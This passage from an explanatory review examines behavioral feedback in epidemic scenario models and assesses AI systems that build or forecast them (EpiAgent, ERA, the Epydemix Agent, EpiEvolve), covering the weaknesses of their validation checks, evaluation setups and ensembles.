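If a treatment halves the risk of death, a model with a fixed schedule for β projects half as many deaths. In a model with this feedback, people relax until deaths return to D*, and infections level off at twice the previous number. Real people respond to more than deaths, so the effect would probably be weaker. Still, a hub comparing scenarios with and without the treatment could get very different results depending on how its teams represented behavior.

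In *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data*, Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani (2025) tested all three approaches on the first COVID-19 wave in nine places. They measured how well each model fitted past data and forecast data not used in the fitting. No model was best overall, and the ranking depended on the place, data quality and the performance measure. The model with separate behavioral groups often did as well as or better than the one using mobility data, even though mobility data gave much more direct information about what people were doing.

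That result is encouraging for scenario hubs, because a six-month projection has no future mobility data to draw on. When the hub left behavior to the teams, Srivastava used the previous year's contact patterns, which assumes that people will respond to the seasons as they did before, regardless of the epidemic. But the comparison covers only the first wave, before vaccines and major variants, so it does not show whether a feedback rule fitted to early 2020 would still hold after two years of fatigue, vaccination and repeated infection. A feedback rule could also conflict with the hub's instructions, as in Round 7, when teams were not supposed to add restrictions as cases rose.

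### Whether rebuilding improved the projections

A model without reinfection cannot properly project the effects of immune escape, so some redesign was necessary whether or not it improved accuracy. There is indirect evidence that redesign also made projections more accurate. Howerton and colleagues did not compare model structures, and the better scores in the Omicron rounds had several other possible causes.

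The teams' own papers do not settle the question either. Srivastava leaves the effect of each modeling decision to future work, and Porebski and colleagues do not compare their new model with the old one on the same round. Until the end of 2021, SIkJalpha's four-week forecasts were about as accurate as the hub ensembles'. Its case forecasts then did badly just before and during the rise of Omicron, around the time of its largest redesign. Omicron made forecasting harder for everyone, so this does not show that the redesign failed. But including variant data did create a new kind of error. The model often correctly projected a surge but overestimated its size.

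Comparing a team's scores over time is also unreliable because one model name can cover many versions. Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2021) note in *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* that IHME changed its model with nearly every release, and that teams did not always document such changes well.

A team could test a rebuild directly by running the old and new versions side by side for several rounds, with the same data and scenarios. Running both live would keep the team from using later knowledge to improve either one. The comparison would be simplest for scenarios that both versions can represent. For the others, the team would have to write down in advance how the old version would approximate the missing mechanism, such as by raising β to stand in for immune escape. The difference in scores would then measure how much accuracy was lost by using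 the approximation.

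## AI systems that build epidemic models

Several research groups now use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for work that modeling teams have done by hand. EpiAgent is the most relevant to scenario hubs because it is meant to automate the model redesign that teams did between rounds. Other systems write forecasting programs, operate an existing modeling library or adapt forecasts when a new variant becomes dominant.

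### How EpiAgent builds a model

*Agentic Framework for Epidemiological Modeling* (Datta, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes EpiAgent as a chain of language model calls with checks between them. Two of the researchers also worked on the University of Virginia model included in the hub's rounds.

A user supplies the scenario in ordinary language. The system finds related passages in epidemiology textbooks and adds them to the prompt. A language model then produces a flow graph, which is a list of health states and the permitted movements between them. For the four-group model with deaths added, the graph is:

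```
S → E → I → R
        I → D
```

The graph contains no equations or numbers, so an error such as a missing flow is easier to find than in hundreds of lines of code. EpiAgent first checks the graph against a fixed list of rules. For example, nobody can recover without having been infected, and nobody can leave the dead group. A language model then checks whether the graph fits the scenario and whether each flow has an epidemiological justification. If the graph fails, EpiAgent generates a new one using a list of the errors.

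Once a graph passes, another language model turns it into equations and code, using a fixed template that returns cumulative infections and deaths for each state. If the code crashes, the error message goes back to the language model for another attempt.

The system then fits the model by reducing squared error in both the weekly figures and their week-to-week changes. By default, all scenarios share one set of fitted disease parameters, so differences between their projections should come from their assumptions. Sharing parameters suits scenarios that differ in future vaccination, but scenarios that differ in waning immunity may each need their own fit.

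The last checks test the model's behavior. No group can have a negative number of people, the population has to stay constant apart from deaths, and cumulative deaths cannot fall. Projections for different scenarios also have to differ in the expected direction. The system then suggests improvements, such as adding seasonal transmission, and repeats the cycle until the model passes or the system reaches its limit on attempts.

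Datta and colleagues deliberately let the fitting produce negative rates, which they treat as a sign that the model's structure is wrong. But according to a verification report reproduced in the paper, the generated code squares its rates, so they could never be negative and that sign would have been lost.

### The test on six hub scenarios

The main test used the six scenarios from Round 17, which combined each of three vaccine recommendations with immune escape of 20% or 50% a year. As expected, projected infections were higher with more immune escape and lower with broader vaccine recommendations.

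One validation report in the paper gives these results, in the model's own units:

| Vaccine recommendation | Peak infections, 20% escape | Peak infections, 50% escape | Deaths, 20% escape | Deaths, 50% escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 39.4 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Ages 65 and over | 9.2 | 24.5 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Everyone eligible | 3.7 | 9.2 | 0.065 | 0.14 |

A random ranking of six numbers would meet all these expectations only 5 times in 720, so the order is unlikely to be luck. But it is weak evidence that the model is right, because the expected order is one of the system's acceptance checks, and a model that fails goes back for revision.

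Datta and colleagues stress that they did not program the ordering by hand, but almost any working model would produce it. If immune escape raises the transmission rate and vaccination removes people from the susceptible group, more escape will increase infections and more vaccination will reduce them, whatever the sizes of the two effects.

A vaccine committee needs to know how large the effects are, but the validation check does not test their size. The validation report marks all six results as consistent, and would have done so even if vaccination had reduced deaths by only 1%. In the table, recommending the vaccine to everyone cuts deaths by about 70%. The hub's human-built models projected a reduction of about a seventh in Round 18, although that round assumed lower uptake. Vaccinating only people aged 65 and over, who make up 18% of the AI-built model's population, halves peak infections.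 Such a large effect is possible when an epidemic is barely growing, but a modeler would want to know why it occurred.

Datta and colleagues do not compare EpiAgent's projections with the eight teams' submissions to Round 17 or describe any test on weeks left out of the fitting. The code template does not include hospital admissions, although they were a Round 17 target. The six-scenario test therefore shows that EpiAgent can turn a hub's instructions into a running model that responds in the right direction, but the model's accuracy is unknown.

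In a second test, EpiAgent was asked to recreate a published model that uses phone mobility data to represent changes in behavior. The projections followed the main trends and peaks in weekly deaths. However, the prompt specified how behavior should affect transmission, so EpiAgent had to implement a known design but did not have to work out that a new one was needed.

### How a wrong graph can give a plausible curve

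Datta and colleagues tested how much the graph checks mattered by removing them. Incorrect graphs then led to incorrect projections in over 87% of cases. This percentage is only a rough guide because they do not say how many graphs it is based on.

The remaining cases, up to 13%, are more troubling because the projections looked right. Suppose a system produces 100 models and 40 have the wrong graph. If 87% of those 40 give visibly wrong results, a reviewer who looks only at the curves will reject 35 and accept the other 5 along with the 60 that have the right graph. About one in 13 of the accepted models will then have the wrong graph, and the reviewer won't be able to tell which from the output.

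Datta and colleagues explain that flexible parameters can hide a structural error. In one example, a graph that omitted loss of immunity gave visibly wrong infection totals. In another, the graph was also wrong, but the fitted parameters compensated, so the curves looked reasonable.

A scenario model can match the course of an epidemic even if it leaves out waning immunity. Suppose R0 is 2.5 and 40% of people are susceptible, so each case infects one other on average and infections stay level. Each month, 2% of the population catches the disease and another 2% loses immunity. A model without waning would have only 28% susceptible after six months, but it can still match the level epidemic if its fitted transmission rate rises by 43%.

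If a vaccination campaign then protects another 10% of the population, all of them previously susceptible, the susceptible share in the true epidemic falls from 40% to 30%, and each case infects 0.75 others. In the wrong model, the share falls from 28% to 18%, and each case infects only 0.64 others. After five generations, new infections fall to 24% of their starting level in the true epidemic and 11% in the model. The model matched the past perfectly but overestimates the benefit of vaccination.

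EpiAgent's most useful finding is that letting the disease parameters vary over time reduced the average national error by about 80%, and adding a neural network reduced it by about 90%. Datta and colleagues also used time-varying parameters in the figure they present as a correct graph with a correct result, so a close fit in that figure is weak evidence for the graph.

The feedback step can make the problem worse. Only one level of immune escape actually occurred, so a scenario that assumed a different level should fit the observed data badly. Yet one report treated a high-escape scenario's worse fit as a sign that the model might not be capturing immune escape properly. Another suggested letting the fitting adjust the strength of immune escape slightly, which would change the assumption the scenario was meant to hold constant and break EpiAgent's own rule against fitting scenario values.

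### When a fixed rule rejects a needed structure

Requiring a constant total population is reasonable for a six-month COVID-19 round because it catches coding errors that create or lose people. A model may need to include births if it covers several years or a disease such as RSV, which mainly endangers infants. Setting births equal to deaths keeps the total constant, but the requirement would still reject models of populations that grow or receive migrants. A better rule would check that the total changes only through the births, deaths and migration that the scenario specifies.

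Some of EpiAgent's rules about flows are more restrictive. Datta and colleagues describe a flow from vaccinated to exposed as invalid, but leaky-vaccine models use this flow to represent breakthrough infections, and Round 17's vaccine was only 65% effective against symptomatic infection. A model without the flow could place only 65% of vaccinated people in the protected group, but that would treat the vaccine as all-or-nothing, which can greatly reduce the projected size of a wave.

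The rules also appear to forbid the flow from recovered to exposed, which a model needs if a new variant can infect people who are immune to the old one. They forbid the flow from susceptible to infectious as well, so they would reject any model that leaves out the latent period, a common simplification.

A graph that EpiAgent approved for the Round 17 scenarios had no breakthrough infections, hospital admissions or separate variants, and it represented immune escape as a higher transmission rate. The Omicron rounds showed that a higher transmission rate is a poor substitute for immune escape. The language model check was designed to catch this kind of structural error, but it listed most of these simplifications and still labeled the graph valid.

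Such rules are useful as warnings. If a graph breaks one, the system could ask a modeler whether the scenario justifies the exception, and record the answer. Automatic rejection is safest for errors that no scenario could justify, such as a negative number of infected people.

EpiAgent used GPT-4o-mini for graphs, GPT-4.1 for code and GPT-4.1-mini for most checks. These models were several generations old by late 2026 and are no longer a good guide to what AI can do. In the paper's comparisons, larger models followed the scenarios more reliably with less guidance, so current ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes. They would still be subject to the same rules, and the epidemic models they build would still need to be tested on future data.

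### Google's forecasting programs

Google's system, Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), has much stronger evidence of accuracy, but for a different task. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model writes a program, the system runs and scores it, and the language model rewrites it to improve the score. For COVID-19, the score was WIS on forecasts of hospital admissions for the current week and the next three.

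Always rewriting the best program could trap the search in one line of improvement. ERA therefore chooses the program with the highest value of:

```
priority = rank + c × (1/n) × √(total visits) / (1 + visits)
```

Rank runs from 0 for the worst program to 1 for the best, n is the number of programs so far, and c is 1. Visits are the number of times the system has worked on a program or its descendants. With 100 programs and 400 total visits, a program ranked 0.90 with 19 visits has a priority of 0.91. A program ranked 0.85 with one visit has a priority of 0.95, so the system tries this less explored program first. Each COVID-19 search produced about 2,000 programs.

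Aygün and colleagues tested the system on the 2024–25 season. For each forecasting period, it selected a program using data from the preceding six weeks. Its average WIS was 26, compared with 29 for the official US ensemble. But the test used data as of May 1, 2025, which included later corrections, while the human teams had only the figures available at the time.

A separate experiment tested many strategies on forecasts made on three dates in April 2025. Some were copies of existing models built from short public descriptions, some combined two models, and others came from AI research tools. Fourteen strategies beat the official ensemble, including ten of the combinations. But the three sets of forecasts covered only six different weeks, and nobody knew beforehand which strategies would beat the ensemble.

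Live forecasts are made before the data are corrected and before anyone can pick the winning models. Google began submitting weekly influenza forecasts in November 2025 and later added COVID-19 and RSV. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists Google's model among the contributors. In April, Google Research (2026) reported that its system was at or near the top of the influenza and COVID-19 leaderboards. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) then evaluated forecasts for the 2025–26 season and found that an ensemble of the AI-written models consistently matched or outperformed the human-curated CDC ensemble.

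Nicholas Reich, who runs the leaderboards, is also a consultant on the project and a co-author of that evaluation. This is less of a concern because the forecasts were submitted before the outcomes were known and a fixed formula determines the score. The live results are strong evidence that AI can write respiratory disease forecasting software at least as good as what expert teams write.

Newer language models improve the system further. Aygün and colleagues ran the same 128-program search with several models on an influenza task, where lower scores are better. The best score was 93 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used in the original experiments, and 73 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 22% improvement. Without the search, the best of 1,000 separate programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 92, roughly matching the older model's result with the search.

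### Running a library and learning from errors

The Epydemix Agent builds models more cautiously than EpiAgent does. In *Driving Epidemic Models with AI Agents*, Gozzi, Cattuto and Vespignani (2026) let an AI agent operate Epydemix, an existing library of tested modeling code. The agent looks up the available models, writes the scenario as a short settings file, runs it and reads a summary of the results. The software checks the settings before running anything, so it can reject a parameter that does not exist or a value outside its allowed range.

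In a case study, the agent compared vaccination strategies for a new respiratory virus in Italy, where hospitals could provide 55,000 beds. In one run, peak demand was about 95,000 beds without vaccination, 81,000 with a slow campaign and 3,200 with a fast one. The two vaccination figures depend on campaign speeds that the agent had to choose, because the prompt gave them only as "low" and "high."

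Gozzi and colleagues then ran 50 sessions on five tasks. The agent used the new interface in half of the sessions and wrote its own code for the library in the rest. They measured time, cost and the amount of text generated. For a task that combined fitting and projection, the interface cut the median cost by 48%. For a comparison of 18 school-closure dates, it increased the cost by 81%, partly because it saved a complete record of each run, which makes the results easier to reproduce. The sessions did not test whether the projections matched real epidemics.

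Restricting the agent to tested code prevents many programming errors but also limits how it can redesign a model. For example, a modeler might need a custom transition function to make transmission fall as deaths rise, but the settings file does not support custom transition functions. The agent then has to write code for the library directly, without the interface's checks.

*EpiEvolve* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to forecast hospitalizations without building a transmission model. It predicts whether hospitalizations in each state will fall substantially, fall moderately, stay stable, rise moderately or rise substantially. Once each outcome is known, the system stores its forecast, the result and a one-sentence explanation of any error. It turns repeated patterns into rules. One rule is to predict a moderate increase when a variant is emerging, at least two of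 the last five weeks were stable and vaccination is below 75%.

Lu and colleagues replayed 81 weeks from June 2021 to December 2022, giving the system each week's outcomes only after it had made its forecasts. Its forecasts were right 62.9% of the time, compared with 56.1% for the same language model without the memory. After a new variant took over, the system needed two weeks instead of five to reach its usual accuracy for the new period. Because both versions used the same model, this is good evidence that the memory helped.

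The comparison with the Forecast Hub's ensemble is much less reliable. The ensemble scored 32.5% overall and 13.9% during the BA.5 period, while random guessing among the five categories would score 20%. Lu and colleagues had to convert the ensemble's 23 quantiles into one category, and chose the category that contained the most quantiles. This method can turn a wide forecast into a prediction of extreme change. For example, if 6 quantiles indicate a substantial fall, 3 a moderate fall, 4 stability, 3 a moderate rise and 7 a substantial rise, the median indicates stability, but the method records a substantial rise.

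Another weakness of the replay is that the language model dates from after the period it was forecasting. Although the system withheld the outcomes, the model's training data may have included information about the Omicron waves, which would give it an advantage that the human forecasters in 2022 did not have.

### Why good forecasts do not validate a scenario model

ERA and EpiEvolve rely on weekly scores to improve. A search that rewards short-term accuracy may not keep a mechanism that matters only later, such as waning immunity. Suppose 60% of people are immune and 1% of them lose protection each week. After three weeks, the susceptible share rises from 40% to 41.8%, which increases transmission by less than 5%. After 26 weeks, the share is about 54%, and transmission is about a third higher than at the start.

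ERA's successful combinations most often included a model based on historical averages for the time of year and another that extended recent trends. These are reasonable choices for forecasting the next few weeks, but like other purely statistical models, they cannot be used to compare vaccine recommendations. Aygün and colleagues distinguish between optimizing predictions and understanding causes.

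Researchers could use simulated epidemics to reward an AI system for finding the right mechanism. They would hide the simulator's equations, let the system build a model from the simulated data, and ask it to project the effects of a vaccination policy that the data did not include. They would then run that policy in the simulator to get the true outcome and score the projection against it.

Google Research reports a similar experiment in neuroscience, in which it gave ERA the wiring diagram of a simulated zebrafish brain without the mathematical rules behind it. The circuits ERA proposed also worked for visual stimuli that had not been used to build them. An AI search can therefore recover a mechanism when it has useful structural information and is tested beyond the original data. The method has not yet been shown to do this for the messier structure of a real epidemic.

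### Whether AI-built models make the same mistakes

If one AI system builds ten models, they may share assumptions that ten human teams would not. Under the formula for averaging correlated errors, averaging twenty models whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 reduces the error variance of a single model by less than 10%, while averaging two models with a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by 25%. These correlations are illustrative, but they show why adding more AI-built models may help less than adding one independent team.

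Some indirect evidence suggests that AI-built models share modeling choices. When Datta and colleagues removed the textbook passages, EpiAgent produced almost the same simple graph for every scenario and often left out waning immunity. Most human teams also left it out in Round 7, so shared errors among AI-built models should be compared with how often human teams err together, not with perfect independence.

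In the Epydemix case study, four runs made the same main modeling decisions. All used a leaky vaccine, the type the library's vaccination module provides. The runs differed in vaccination speed, the start date and the size of the contact reductions, which the prompt had left open. Combining the four would show some uncertainty about those quantities but none about the type of vaccine. Their agreement came partly from shared instructions and software, so it does not show what the language model would have chosen on its own.

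Google's results are more encouraging for forecasting. Martinson and colleagues describe the AI-written models as methodologically diverse, and combining them worked well in live use. Aygün and colleagues compared the text of the generated programs and found that they formed distinct groups. But this doesn't show whether the forecasts fail in the same week, since a historical average and a trend model can have very different code and both miss a new variant.

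Asking one language model to check another's work may not help if both tend to miss the same errors. EpiAgent used closely related models to write and review its simulators. Researchers could test for shared errors by giving the same scenario to language models from different companies, then comparing how strongly errors correlate within each company's models and across companies. They should include human teams' projections from the same dates, because a new variant can make everyone wrong at once.

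Until such results are available, a hub can limit the risk by combining all the models from one AI system into a single entry. If two of eight human teams include an important mechanism, they have 25% of the weight in an equally weighted pool. Adding eight AI-built models without the mechanism would cut that share to 12.5%, but adding them as one combined entry would cut it only to 22%.
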